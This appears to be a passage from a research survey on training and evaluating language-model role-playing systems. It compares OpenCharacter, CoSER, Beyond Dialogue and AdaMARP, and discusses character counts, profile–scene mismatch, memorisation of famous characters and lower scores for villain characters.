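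The improvement in style is more relevant, but the judges can be too generous when scoring style. Samuel and colleagues describe three models that played a 22-year-old writer from London describing a work of art. The judges gave them 4.5, 4.5 and 4.0, while human raters gave them 2.0, 2.0 and 3.0, because the answers didn't sound like a writer's and only one sounded at all British. Over 100 personas, the automatic and human scores agreed fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.75. But that check covered GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA 2 models, whose scores are further apart than those in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

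The small fall in persona consistency could be chance, since there was so little room for improvement. It might also come from the training data. A short answer about brain cells uses hardly any of Whitfield's profile, so the training example includes many details that don't affect the response. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) treats such details as noise. The Kuaishou GameMind Lab, which developed the models, compares each profile with the finished conversation and deletes every item that the character's replies never reflect. Its model was more consistent with this filter than without it. Nobody seems to have tried this filter on OpenCharacter's data.

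The test also left out full character profiles, the part of the method that most clearly distinguishes OpenCharacter. Wang and colleagues trained the model on these profiles but ran PersonaGym with only the one-line personas. The scores show that the training carried over to new characters with very short descriptions, but they don't measure how well the model follows a long one, which matters to a user who writes two pages about Whitfield.

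PersonaGym also doesn't check whether the model would make the decisions a particular person would make. *Beyond Recall* (2026) argues that a model can keep up a persona's voice without anticipating the person's choices. This is hard to test for an invented character like Whitfield, because there is no real person whose choices we could compare with the model's.

### Does the number of characters matter?

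Wang and colleagues attribute the generalisation to the large number and variety of their characters. Their experiments cannot confirm this, because they vary how the answers are made but use about 20,000 characters in every version of the training data.

A proper test would vary only the number of characters. It could, for example, use 60,000 answers to the same 20,000 questions, all written by the same model. One version would spread them over 20,000 characters with three answers each, another over 200 characters with 300 answers each, and a third over 20 characters. If the model trained on 20,000 characters did best on new characters, the number would matter. If the model trained on 200 did just as well, most of the 20,000 would be unnecessary. The second result is plausible, because each question would have three different answers in every version, so ignoring the profile would always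 raise the loss by the same $\ln 3$.

Other role-playing projects do not seem to have run this test, and they vary widely in how many characters they use. Lu and colleagues spread RoleMRC's 37,900 examples over 10,200 characters. *CharDuplex* (2026), a system for spoken conversation, has a similar number of dialogues, 40,608, but only 70 characters. Yang and colleagues trained SimsChat on 68 characters, and KuaiRP used 25. CharDuplex and SimsChat were both tested on characters outside their training data, so developers evidently aim at new characters even with small casts. Comparing the systems' scores would not help, because the systems have different base models and tests.

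RoleMRC's results are mixed on whether 10,000 characters from Persona Hub are enough to beat a general assistant. Lu and colleagues trained two base models on RoleMRC, together with other role-play and general data, and tested them on Character-LLM's single questions. The best Qwen2.5 7B version scored 6.53 out of 7, compared with 6.25 for Alibaba's assistant built on the same base. The best Llama 3.1 8B version scored 6.518, very slightly below Meta's assistant at 6.524. The test uses famous characters, so it is a poor guide to how the models would play Whitfield.

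Other experiments vary something close to the number of characters:

- Lee and colleagues trained one model on all 197,000 of their examples and another on a third of them. The scores were 4.17 and 4.14. The number of descriptions and the amount of data changed together, but tripling both made almost no difference.
- *PsyMem* (2025) added general questions answered in character, which is the kind of data OpenCharacter uses. Fidelity was best with 1,500 such examples and worse with 3,000, perhaps because GPT's way of writing began to dominate.
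- *Adversarial Closed-Loop Curriculum for Evolving Role-Playing Agents* (2026) trains a second model to rewrite the role-playing model's practice scenarios so that they expose its weaknesses. Rewriting both the profile and the preceding conversation worked better than rewriting either alone.

The last result suggests that varied situations matter, as well as varied characters. OpenCharacter has many characters, but they mostly answer the kinds of questions people would ask an assistant.

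*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) varies the number of personas while keeping the amount of data fixed. It trains a probe to read a model's preferences between tasks from its internal activity, then tests the probe while the model plays a persona that was absent from the probe's training data. With 2,000 tasks in every case, the average correlation between predicted and actual preferences rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four. This supports the idea that variety helps with new personas even without extra data. But the experiment trained only the probe, not the language model, and used at most four training personas.

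Persona Hub's own evidence for using large numbers of personas comes from mathematics. According to *AgentRefine* (2025), training data made with Persona Hub's personas was still bringing improvements at a million examples. This doesn't show that a model needs a million characters to learn role-playing, because the personas were used to prompt different mathematics problems.

### The larger model as a rival

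Wang and colleagues' most awkward result is that LLaMA-3 70B Instruct scored 4.58 without any role-play training. This model also wrote OpenCharacter's training answers. Training on those answers narrowed the gap between the 8B model and the 70B model from 0.13 to 0.06.

That makes it hard to say what the 8B model learned. It may have learned to use profiles because it saw so many of them. It may also have picked up the larger model's general way of answering in character, and a few dozen characters might have been enough for that. The experiment with 20, 200 and 20,000 characters would help separate these explanations, because the larger model would be the same each time.

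Larger general models also outscored smaller models trained for the task in other studies. Lee and colleagues' best 7B model scored 4.24 on new descriptions, while LLaMA-3 70B Instruct scored 4.39 without their training. In *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, the untrained 32B version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 74.6 on characters from unseen films, higher than any of the trained 7B versions.

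The main counterexample comes from Samuel and colleagues' PersonaGym tests, in which LLaMA-3.3 70B scored 4.36, below LLaMA-3 8B with 4.49. Wang and colleagues used an earlier version of the 70B model and different judges, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other. But they show that one cannot assume a larger model will play a persona better without testing it.

A small trained model can still run on much cheaper hardware. At two bytes per weight, an 8B model takes up about 16 GB and a 70B model about 140 GB. The 8B model fits on a single consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory, the hardware KuaiRP's developers targeted. For a game that must run on such a card, getting half the benefit of the larger model may be well worth the training. A developer who can afford to run the 70B model can put Whitfield's profile in its prompt and start at once.

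## Characters taken from books: CoSER, Beyond Dialogue and AdaMARP

LLaMA-3 70B generated all the dialogue for OpenCharacter's characters. Novelists have written thousands of characters who sound different from one another, so several groups have taken their training data from published fiction.

Unlike questions to an assistant, novels can also have scenes where several people talk, each wanting something from the others, and narrators who report what someone thinks but does not say. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024) chose novels and scripts for *Beyond Dialogue* because dialogue written by GPT models seemed to them less human and less true to the characters.

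Fiction has its own problems. Many of the books are under copyright, and tests on characters from famous books may partly measure what the model has memorized. The data are also noisy, because software has to work out where a scene begins and who is speaking. Yu and colleagues tried five models on this task. GPT-4o did best, with 89% recall and 96% accuracy. Qwen1.5-72B, which they could run without paying for each request, reached 68% and 71%.

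### From a novel to a set of scenes

CoSER (Coordinating LLM-Based Persona Simulation of Established Roles) is the largest of these projects to work only from books. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from OpenCharacter's, started with the top 1,000 titles on a Goodreads list of the best books ever. They obtained the text of 771 and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to extract 29,798 conversations involving 17,966 characters.

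The software first cuts each book into pieces at chapter headings. If a piece ends in the middle of a scene, Claude flags the unfinished part and the software moves it to the start of the next piece. Claude then summarises each episode, records what the main characters go through, and extracts the conversations. Claude often garbles long passages when copying them, so it gives only the first and last sentence of an episode, and the software finds the matching text in the book.

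Each conversation comes with a description of the situation and what each character wants from it. Claude's first descriptions often lacked detail, so it adds more in response to a second request, without revealing what happens next. Finally, Claude matches different names for the same person, such as Lord Snow and Jon Snow, and writes a profile of each character from everything it has extracted.

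A message in CoSER can contain speech, a physical action and a private thought. For example, a character might think that he is nervous, take a deep breath and then agree to the plan. The speech always comes from the book, but Claude may infer the thoughts and actions from the context. Claude also wrote all of the profiles and some of the thoughts, so not all of the text in CoSER's data comes from the books.

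Wang and colleagues say they will not distribute the novels' raw text and that users must get permission for derivative works, but the conversations still contain the characters' original lines. AdaMARP, which took scenes from 81 books of the same kind, limits that part of its data to research. A company that wanted to sell a model trained on either collection would have to resolve the copyright issues itself.

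### Learning every part in a scene

Most earlier systems trained a model on one character's side of a conversation. CoSER trains it on everyone's. For each character $c$ in a scene, the developer writes an instruction $i_c$ containing the situation, the character's profile and motives, and the profiles of the others. The loss for the scene is

$$-\sum_{c}\;\sum_{t\,:\,s_t=c}\log P(m_t\mid i_c, m_1\ldots m_{t-1};\theta)$$

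where $m_t$ is the $t$-th message and $s_t$ is the character who speaks it. A scene between Harry, Ron and Hermione gives three training examples with the same text. Ron's lines are the target in one of them and part of the input in the other two. This lets the model practise minor characters as well as heroes, including some with no detailed profile, whom it has to play from the situation alone.

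This design gives the model less reason to use the profile than OpenCharacter's does. OpenCharacter pairs the same question with a different answer for each of three characters, whereas only one person speaks next at any point in a novel. By the middle of a scene, the model can also copy Ron's manner from his earlier lines, so the profile probably matters most the first time a character speaks.

Wang and colleagues vary the instructions so that the model does not depend on one format. Some instructions leave out the other characters' profiles, the plot summary or the motives, and some of the training conversations omit the thoughts. The model also learns to describe how the surroundings react and to predict who will speak next. The training data includes Tulu 3, a set of general instructions, which helps the model keep its other abilities. CoSER 8B and CoSER 70B are fine-tuned versions of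 Meta's Llama 3.1 assistants.

### Scoring a scene by its flaws

To test a model, Wang and colleagues have it act out a scene from a book, playing all the characters. They call this given-circumstance acting, after an exercise by the theatre director Konstantin Stanislavski. Each character sees the situation and its own motives but not the others' private thoughts. CoSER 70B chooses who speaks next, GPT-4o describes the surroundings, and the scene lasts at most 20 turns.

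GPT-4o then compares the result with the original conversation and lists the flaws, giving each a severity from 1 to 5. It does this separately for how human the characters seem, how faithful they are, how well the story develops and how closely it follows the book. For each heading, the score is

$$s = 100 - 5\sum_f v_f + 1.5\,n$$

where $v_f$ is the severity of flaw $f$ and $n$ is the number of messages. The last term compensates for the fact that a longer scene has more room for flaws. A scene of 16 messages with flaws of severity 4, 3, 3, 1 and 1 would score $100 - 60 + 24 = 64$.

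The test uses 200 conversations from the last tenth of each book. Human raters also scored seven of the models on 60 of them.

| Model | GPT-4o's score, out of 100 | Human score, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.95 | 4.97 |
| CoSER 70B | 59.06 | 6.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.22 | 6.20 |
| CoSER 8B | 56.45 | 4.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 55.49 | not rated |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 52.99 | 3.60 |

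Training raised the scores of both Llama models by about 3.5 points, and CoSER 8B scored higher than the untrained 70B model. CoSER 70B came first by a clear margin in the human ratings. When GPT-4o was the judge, it scored its own performance slightly higher than CoSER 70B's, which Wang and colleagues attribute to model judges' tendency to give higher scores to their own style.

The human ratings have weaknesses too. Three raters each scored a different 20 scenes, so their agreement can't be measured. They also saw the original conversation, which may have led them to reward resemblance to the book. BLEU, which counts short sequences of words shared with the original, agreed with their preferences 75% of the time, compared with 69% for GPT-4o. CoSER 70B's BLEU score was 58% higher than that of the best model from another developer.

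An example in *ACTOR* (2026) shows more clearly what the training changes. Two language models acted out a scene in which the characters discuss a model of a dome. Qwen2.5 7B, a general assistant, had one character address himself by name, then had both characters declare their shared purpose and describe almost the same handshake. CoSER 8B avoided the repetition and had a character ask about the dome's shape, but the conversation soon turned to vague reassurance.

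### Books left out of training

Half of the 200 test conversations come from books that CoSER's models were not trained on. Wang and colleagues report that the results follow the same pattern in both halves, and conclude that the skill carries over to new characters. This is better evidence than Neeko's single held-out character. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) has since used the same split of 100 conversations from seen books and 100 from unseen ones.

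However, an unseen book can still contain characters the model was trained on. CoSER's list includes all seven Harry Potter novels, so the model could have been trained to play Ron in one volume and then tested on him in another, unless the split kept each series together. The unseen books also come from the same list of favourites as the rest, so their characters are a poor stand-in for one like Eleanor Whitfield.

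Wang and colleagues also used three existing multiple-choice tests. In one of them, LifeChoice, the model predicts a decision that a character makes in a novel. CoSER 70B was right 93.5% of the time, compared with 86.5% for Llama 3.1 70B and 76.0% for GPT-4o. CoSER 8B scored 69.5%, up from 61.1% before training.

Trained without the private thoughts, the 8B model scored only 59.9% on LifeChoice, slightly below the untrained model, so its whole gain on this test depended on the thoughts. Claude inferred some of those thoughts, so the result supports adding a model's interpretation to the author's text rather than using the text alone. The 70B model scored 93.2% without the thoughts, so it hardly needed them on this test.

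### When the scene does not match the profile

CoSER's profiles cover a character's whole story, while each training scene shows only a few minutes of it. Yu and colleagues had already identified this mismatch as a fault in training data taken from books. In one example, Hermione's profile calls her bookish, verbose, encouraging and bossy. In the scene, she quotes a saying about preparation and urges Harry to practise his spells once more. They judge that this shows her as bookish and encouraging, but not as verbose or bossy.

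Beyond Dialogue checked 800 scenes from an existing collection of Harry Potter dialogue and found that nearly 70% failed to match the character's profile in some way, with 51% failing to match on speaking style. If the prompt includes the word "bossy" but the lines that follow are not bossy, a model trained on them learns to largely ignore the word.

A simplified calculation shows how quickly this weakens the training. Suppose half the characters in a corpus have "bossy" in their profile, and the model has to predict whether a given scene will contain bossy behaviour. If the labelled characters are always bossy and the others never are, ignoring the label costs $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats per scene. Now suppose the labelled characters are bossy in 50% of their scenes and the others in 30%. Bossy behaviour then occurs in 40% of all scenes, and the cost of ignoring the label is

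$$H(0.4) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[H(0.5)+H(0.3)\big] \approx 0.673 - 0.652 = 0.021$$

where $H(p) = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$ is the loss of the best possible prediction for an event with probability $p$. These percentages are invented, but with them the pressure to use the label falls by a factor of about 33.

### Fitting the profile to the scene

Yu and colleagues solve this by changing the profile. They extracted 3,552 two-person scenes with 311 characters, 280 of them Chinese, from 123 novels and scripts. GPT-4o then picks out the character traits and speaking styles that appear in each scene. It also judges the personality type the character shows, rates six basic emotions from 0 to 10, and rates how close the two speakers are.

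The software then rewrites the profile for that scene. It drops the traits that do not appear, leaving Hermione only bookish and encouraging, and adds the emotions and the closeness between the characters, which no fixed profile could contain. Using GPT-4o to help extract and check the scenes cost about 5 cents per scene, compared with about a dollar for a human annotator. At 5 cents per scene, the whole collection would cost about $170.

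The same analysis provides a second kind of training data, called alignment tasks. In these, the model reads a finished scene and explains, for example, which lines show Hermione's style. Each scene gives five tasks, one for each aspect of the profile. Yu and colleagues hoped this would teach the model how a trait appears in particular sentences, since ordinary training only pairs a whole profile with a whole conversation.

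Beyond Dialogue trained Qwen2 7B on several versions of the data, adding casual conversation to keep the total amount the same. The main score is the average of the five aspects, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Training data | Average | Character traits | Speaking style |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.95 | 75.39 | 77.68 |
| Scenes with the original profiles | 78.34 | 74.91 | 78.59 |
| Scenes with adjusted profiles | 79.42 | 76.43 | 81.28 |
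| Adjusted profiles and alignment tasks | 80.79 | 78.67 | 82.52 |

With the original profiles, the model showed slightly fewer of the listed character traits than before training, as the theory predicts. With the adjusted profiles, it showed more than before training. The same happened with a second model, Mistral Nemo, whose average fell from 77.53 to 76.89 with the original profiles and rose to 78.55 with the adjusted ones. The averages have a standard error of about 1.6 points, so any one of these changes could be due to chance. But Yu and colleagues found that the full method's gain over the untrained Qwen2 was statistically significant.

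Beyond Dialogue also removed the alignment tasks one at a time and replaced each with more casual conversation. Without the task on character traits, the score for traits dropped from 78.67 to 73.75. Without the task on style, the style score dropped from 82.52 to 78.99. Removing any of the other three tasks did less damage to the score for the aspect it covered.

This shows that each task improves what it is meant to improve, but the tasks closely resemble the test. GPT-4o labeled the traits in the training scenes and later in the trained model's own conversations, using the same five headings, so the model may have learned what GPT-4o labels as a sign of bossiness.

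The test covered 15 characters from the training data and 15 new ones, each in ten conversations. Yu and colleagues' main results combine all 30 rather than comparing the two groups, so the improvement could be larger for the characters the model was trained on.

### Should a character always show every trait?

A mismatch between profile and scene is sometimes good writing. Hermione is bossy, for example, but she might not be when she is frightened or grieving. Yu and colleagues' adjusted profiles list only traits that the scene shows, so a model trained on them could learn to display every trait in its prompt within a few lines.

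A user who describes Eleanor Whitfield as inquisitive, respectful of history and secretly impatient would then see all three traits in every conversation. This would score well on Beyond Dialogue's test, which measures character and style by counting how many of the listed traits appear in five turns.

One of CoSER's examples shows what such a model might miss. Cersei Lannister, the queen from *A Song of Ice and Fire*, holds back her anger in the original conversation. CoSER 70B reproduced this restraint, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet portrayed her with her usual arrogance and pride, which fit her reputation better than they fit the scene.

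CoSER deals with the problem by adding the character's motives in the scene to the prompt, which can explain why someone proud is keeping quiet. Removing these motives from the test prompts lowered GPT-4o's score from 59.95 to 56.34 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 52.99 to 49.63. CoSER 70B's score fell by only 1.35 points and CoSER 8B's did not fall, perhaps because their training had included prompts without motives. The emotions added in Beyond Dialogue serve a similar purpose. A prompt with the full profile, the motives and the mood would give the model both the character's usual personality and the reason she is behaving differently in the scene, but neither team tested that combination against a trimmed profile.

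### New characters in the middle of a story

AdaMARP, from January 2026, lets the characters change during a conversation, whereas most role-playing systems fix the cast before it starts. One model, the scene manager, can open a scene, choose the next speaker, move the action elsewhere, introduce a character or end the story. When it introduces a character, it writes a name, a profile and a motive. A second model, the actor, then plays that character without further training.

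The actor's messages combine four elements: thoughts in square brackets, actions in parentheses, changes in the surroundings in angle brackets, and speech without marks. The surroundings are the main addition to CoSER's format, where a separate role usually describes them. A character can hear a noise behind a door and react to it within a single message.

The profile has seven parts:

- identity and appearance
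- personality and psychology
- speaking style
- abilities, interests and achievements
- social and historical context
- personal history, including the stage the character has reached in the story
- relationships with other characters

The training data come from books and from invented stories. GPT-5-Chat extracted 4,443 episodes from 81 books, which became 12,525 training conversations because most episodes appear several times, each with a different character as the lead. Novels rarely introduce people or change location in the middle of a conversation, so a language model also invented 9,900 stories on 20 themes, such as rescue, betrayal and apocalypse, each with at least one change of scene and one new arrival.

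*AdaMARP* compares its collection with earlier ones. The table below gives some of its figures. Completeness is measured against the first six parts of the profile.

| Collection | Characters | Conversations | Average turns | Parts missing from the profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character-LLM | 9 | 14,300 | 13.2 | No single profile; facts spread over scenes |
| RoleLLM | 100 | 168,093 | 2 | All, in the released data |
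| CharacterGLM | 250 | 1,034 | 15.8 | Most characters have no full profile |
| DITTO | 4,002 | 7,186 | 5.1 | Personality, speaking style |
| SimsChat | 68 | 13,971 | 10.3 | Social context |
| Beyond Dialogue | 331 | 3,552 | 6.5 | Abilities, personal history |
| CoSER | 17,966 | 29,798 | 13.2 | Speaking style |
| AdaMARP | 29,335 | 22,425 | 20.1 | None |

Yu and colleagues count 311 characters in Beyond Dialogue. A more detailed breakdown in *AdaMARP* lists 2,608 characters from books and 29,701 invented ones, or 32,309 in total, but its model does not learn to play all of them. Each invented story yields one training example, in which the model learns only the main character's lines and gets the other characters' lines as context. It therefore learns to play at most 9,900 of the invented characters, and about 12,500 characters in total. CoSER has fewer characters but trains on every speaker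 in a scene.

CoSER's profiles don't describe how a character talks, so the model has to infer this from earlier lines or remember it from the book. It can do neither when a new character, such as Eleanor Whitfield, speaks for the first time.

### A test made from the same kind of story

AdaMARP trained Llama 3.1 8B on its data for eight epochs, using a single GPU, and tested the model on 100 invented stories of 20 turns each. GPT-5-Chat judged the results on 12 qualities, scoring each from 0 to 10. The 8B model averaged 8.89, just ahead of GPT-4o mini at 8.78 and behind GPT-5-Chat itself at 9.10 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 9.27.

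*AdaMARP* also lists Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a score of 8.07, among the models that the 8B model beat. That score seems to be a mistake, because the same numbers appear in an appendix as Gemini's scores with GPT-4o mini as the judge. With GPT-5-Chat as the judge, Gemini scored 9.01, above the 8B model.

The team set aside 100 test stories, five for each of the 20 themes, from the same synthetic collection as the training data, so the model had already trained on the same themes, message format and kinds of plot twist. The characters were new only in the sense that the team discarded any story whose main character's name had already appeared and checked by hand that the opening situations differed.

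The test also doesn't measure how well the actor plays characters who arrive in the middle of a story, though these characters are AdaMARP's most distinctive feature. The judge scores only the main character's lines, so a high score shows only that the main character reacts sensibly to a newcomer.

CharacterBench gives an independent check. The AdaMARP team ran both tests on its own model and on models trained with the other two collections.

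| Model and training data | AdaMARP's test, out of 10 | CharacterBench, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, no role-play training | 8.37 | 3.64 |
| The same, trained on Beyond Dialogue | 6.61 | 3.43 |
| The same, trained on CoSER | 8.15 | 3.54 |
| The same, trained on AdaMARP | 8.72 | 3.68 |
| CoSER 8B, as released | 8.32 | 3.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on AdaMARP | 8.89 | 3.52 |

AdaMARP's Llama model scores well above CoSER 8B on AdaMARP's own test, but level with it on CharacterBench. Training on AdaMARP's data improves Qwen2.5 by 0.35 out of 10 on AdaMARP's test, but by only 0.04 out of 5 on CharacterBench. Most of the advantage seems to come from familiarity with the type of story and format used in AdaMARP's test. Separately, three people preferred the trained Qwen2.5 to the untrained version about 80% of the time, but the scenes they judged also began from the 100 test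 stories.

The table also shows that training on either of the other two collections made Qwen2.5 worse on both tests, although each collection had improved a similar model on its own developers' test. Part of the drop on AdaMARP's test is due to format, since Beyond Dialogue has no thoughts or surroundings, but format cannot explain the drop on CharacterBench, which scores single replies. Evidently, training on hundreds or thousands of characters can still leave a model less able to play other characters in other settings.

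One likely cause is a lack of general training data. When AdaMARP added 22,425 general instructions from Tulu 3, the Llama model's CharacterBench score rose from 3.52 to 3.57, but its score on AdaMARP's own test fell by 0.09. The model had started from a Llama version without instruction training, so it had more to gain from general instructions than a model already trained as an assistant would.

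### Extracted or invented dialogue

Wang and colleagues argue that real dialogue from novels is better training data than synthetic dialogue. They cite Higgs-Llama-3-70B, a model trained on synthetic conversations, which scored 54.74 on CoSER's test, below Llama 3.1 70B at 55.49. But Higgs is built on the older Llama 3, and the difference is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Higgs was also made by another company with its own data and methods, so its score is weak evidence about synthetic data in general.

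AdaMARP reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Training Qwen2.5 on the extracted scenes alone raised its score from 8.37 to 8.49, and adding the invented stories raised it to 8.72. Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.70 when trained on the extracted scenes alone and 8.89 when trained on the full collection. The largest change was in following the message format and other rules, where Llama's score rose from 6.45 to 9.49.

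Adding the invented stories also increased the number of messages from 177,000 to 450,000, so some of the improvement may come from having more data. The test also consisted of invented stories, while CoSER's consisted of scenes from novels, so in both projects the training data that performed better was the same kind as the test data.

The team did not train a model on the invented stories alone, which would have shown whether the novels contributed anything. A fair comparison would also need equal amounts of training data from each source and a test drawn from neither, such as scenes from unpublished novels.

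## Famous names and invented people: is the model playing or remembering?

Most role-play tests use characters that language models have already read about. CoSER's scenes come from popular novels, RoleLLM's cast includes Jack Sparrow and Shrek, and DITTO chose its characters for their fame. A model that plays Harry Potter well in such a test may have followed the profile in its prompt, or it may have remembered the books and hardly needed the profile. Remembering books would not help it play an invented character such as Eleanor Whitfield.

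*PersonaArena* adds that famous characters are often exaggerated, so they are a poor guide to how a model would play an ordinary person. It instead uses 1,000 profiles that a language model wrote from people's blogs, with names and addresses replaced. But with no famous characters for comparison, its scores cannot show how much memory helps. To find that out, researchers have either hidden a famous character's name or compared famous characters with invented ones.

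### Taking the name away

In a March 2026 test, Peng and Chen replaced only the played character's name with a neutral label, so Harry Potter became an anonymous character whose friends include Ron and Hermione. After the model answered, they put the real name back so that the label could not affect the scoring.

They tested three general models on two existing benchmarks. CharacterEval has 77 characters and 8,032 questions in Chinese, and uses a reward model (a model trained to predict human ratings) to score each answer from 1 to 5 on 12 qualities. RoleAgentBench has 54 characters from English and Chinese scripts. On this benchmark, GPT-4o mini compared the answers given with and without the character's name, and an answer won only if GPT-4o mini chose it both when it was shown first and when it was shown second.

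On CharacterEval, removing the name lowered GPT-4o's average for consistency with the character by 0.09 points, while the other two models' averages barely changed. These are the five scores behind those averages, first with the name and then without it:

| Quality | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing knowledge | 2.51, 2.46 | 2.67, 2.66 | 2.04, 2.10 |
| Accuracy of knowledge | 3.03, 2.99 | 3.19, 3.18 | 3.01, 3.03 |
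| Avoiding hallucination | 3.02, 2.97 | 3.29, 3.25 | 3.03, 3.05 |
| Behaviour | 2.84, 2.61 | 3.79, 3.78 | 3.27, 3.21 |
| Speech | 3.02, 2.94 | 3.32, 3.28 | 3.19, 3.19 |

Only GPT-4o's falls in behaviour and speech were statistically significant. On RoleAgentBench, the judge also preferred the answers given with the name more often.

The knowledge scores barely moved, though they should have fallen most if the name mainly helped the models recall facts. One likely reason is that the models still identified the characters. In one example, Professor McGonagall asks an anonymous Draco Malfoy about provoking Potter in their first flying lesson, and the model's reply mentions Longbottom's Remembrall and insults Potter as a Gryffindor. Peng and Chen acknowledge that other people's names can give a character away. The fall of 0.09 therefore measures what the name adds when many other clues remain,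 and memory as a whole could contribute more.

More thorough anonymisation can remove most of those clues. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well assistants remember what users want, using four simulated users based on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*. To stop the assistant from guessing the users' preferences from the shows, the researchers replaced workplaces and locations as well as names. A language model given the characters' identities predicted 53.2% of their preferences. With only the anonymised profiles, it predicted 46.4%, close to the 45.2% expected by chance. The sample was small, and the experiment measured recognition rather than acting.

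*Memory-Driven Role-Playing* (Wang, You et al., 2026) includes this comparison in a benchmark drawn from 16 novels. One score, from 1 to 10, measures how similar a model's answers are with and without the character's name. Another measures how faithful the anonymous answer is to the original character, using the correct response as a reference. In English, Qwen3 8B scored 8.67 for similarity and 7.52 for faithfulness, while the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B scored 7.38 and 5.94. The similarity score is hard to interpret alone, because a model can also score well by recognising the character without the name or by giving the same bland answer both times.

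### What a personality type recovers

Peng and Chen then tried to make up for the missing name by adding a Myers-Briggs personality type to the prompt, one of 16 types with codes such as INTJ. They got the type by having the model fill in a 60-item questionnaire in character, by having it answer open questions that Gemini then assessed, or by looking up public votes on the Personality Database website.

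On the 43 CharacterEval characters with an entry on that website, GPT-4o's average score across the five qualities rose from 2.80 to 2.98 with the questionnaire, 2.96 with the interview and 2.88 with the public's votes. The largest gain was about twice what GPT-4o had lost without the name. But Gemini gained at most 0.04, and Llama lost about 0.01 with every method, so Peng and Chen's claim of a consistent improvement depends largely on GPT-4o's results.

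Learning more about the characters probably doesn't explain GPT-4o's gain either. When the model fills in the questionnaire, it uses the same anonymous profile, so the resulting type contains no new information. The public's votes do contain new information, but they helped GPT-4o least.

Asking for a personality may simply have made GPT-4o describe more actions. With the questionnaire, its behaviour score rose from 2.54 to 3.34 and its score for varied expression from 2.02 to 2.94, but accuracy fell from 3.02 to 2.92. Peng and Chen note that the answers contained more actions, and in their example Malfoy scoffs and crosses his arms. If stage directions raise the reward model's scores, much of the recovery could come from the change in format.

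Two psychology students who knew the Harry Potter books also preferred Gemini's answers with a personality type. They did not compare answers with and without the character's name, so no human judged the study's main finding.

### Known and unknown characters in the same format

*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, January 2026) compared 109 known characters with 102 unknown ones. "Known" means the model has probably read about the character in pre-training. The paper tested five models, all of them general-purpose.

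Earlier comparisons were difficult because famous and invented characters usually had different kinds of profile. Jun and colleagues gave every character a profile with the same 28 fields, in five groups: personal attributes, personality traits, relationships, motivations and abilities. For the famous characters, Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised fan-written pages about 34 films, series and animations. For the invented ones, software combined random attributes, Claude rejected incoherent combinations, and another model wrote stories about the remaining characters. Claude then summarised the stories in the same format. The profiles averaged 622 words for famous characters and 551 for invented ones.

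This let them vary three things:

- familiarity, meaning whether the character was known or unknown
- structure, meaning whether the profile was a set of labelled fields or continuous prose with the same content
- disposition, meaning whether GPT-4o classed the character as moral or immoral

They tested each model with PersonaGym's interview questions and with scenes in the style of CoSER, in which three characters talk for 18 turns. GPT-4o scored both. The table shows how much each score changed from known to unknown characters and from moral to immoral ones.

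| Model | PersonaGym, unknown | PersonaGym, immoral | CoSER, unknown | CoSER, immoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | −0.07 | −0.35 | +2.77 | −6.00 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.04 | −0.33 | +1.70 | −8.40 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | −0.05 | −0.32 | +2.00 | −5.89 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.00 | −0.20 | +2.01 | −6.53 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +0.01 | −0.29 | +4.53 | −9.22 |

Familiarity made almost no difference in the interviews. In the longer scenes, the unknown characters scored slightly higher, though the difference was statistically significant only for DeepSeek. Jun and colleagues suggest that remembered facts may help with a single question but compete with the profile and the scene as a conversation goes on. Structure also had little effect, and its direction varied between models.

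They also swapped the personal attributes of known characters with those of similar unknown ones. If recognising a famous identity helped a lot, scores should have fallen more for the known characters. In the interviews, scores for known characters fell by 0.17 and 0.16 points with the two models tested, and scores for unknown characters fell by 0.18 and 0.11. These small losses probably came from attributes that no longer fitted the rest of the profile.

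This is encouraging for anyone who wants a general model to play Eleanor Whitfield from a full profile. Jun and colleagues say their result may not hold for shorter or poorer profiles. A one-sentence persona leaves the model to fill in much more from memory. The invented characters may also have been unusually easy to play, since language models wrote their stories. The study included no model trained for role-play, so it does not show whether training on famous characters makes a model worse at using profiles.

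### Why villains score lower

The large gap was between moral and immoral characters. In the scenes, all five models did worse when at least two of the three characters were immoral. Part of the gap in the interviews may come from the test itself, because PersonaGym, unlike CoSER, has a toxicity control task that rewards civil answers, which a faithful villain would not always give.

As the number of immoral characters in a scene increased, scores fell most steeply for the motivation fields, especially morality and goals. They fell less for abilities and relationships, and hardly at all for personality traits. A model can evidently portray an outgoing or anxious character more easily than one pursuing a cruel goal.

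To check that disposition was the cause, Jun and colleagues had Claude rewrite moral profiles as immoral and immoral profiles as moral, without changing the personal attributes. Qwen3 235B's CoSER score fell by 22.17 points when moral characters became immoral, but rose by only 3.47 when immoral characters became moral.

The rewriting itself may have done some damage. Suppose it costs $c$ points in either direction, and an immoral disposition costs $d$. Then

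$$d + c = 22.17, \qquad d - c = 3.47$$

which gives a $d$ of about 12.8 and a $c$ of about 9.4. The same calculation for DeepSeek V3.2 gives 10.8 and 9.1. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that disposition has a large effect even after allowing for damage from the rewriting. Changing only the morality field of a moral character lowered the two models' scores by 11.55 and 12.77 points.

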